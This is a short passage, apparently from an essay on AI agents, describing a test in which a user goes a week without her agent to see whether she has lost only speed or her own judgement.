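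**What happens when the agent is switched off.** The user could go without the agent for a week, after making sure that no bills fall due. Some difficulty is normal. She will be slower, and relying on the agent doesn't in itself make her less free, just as relying on a wheelchair doesn't make a person less free. The scale that Sharma and colleagues use for dependence runs from people who function normally without AI to people who can't get through the day without it. The evaluator should look mainly at her judgement. If she takes an hour to answer mail that the agent handles in a minute, she has lost only time. But if she reads a message from an old friend asking for a favour and has no idea whether she wants to say yes, the agent has been replacing her.
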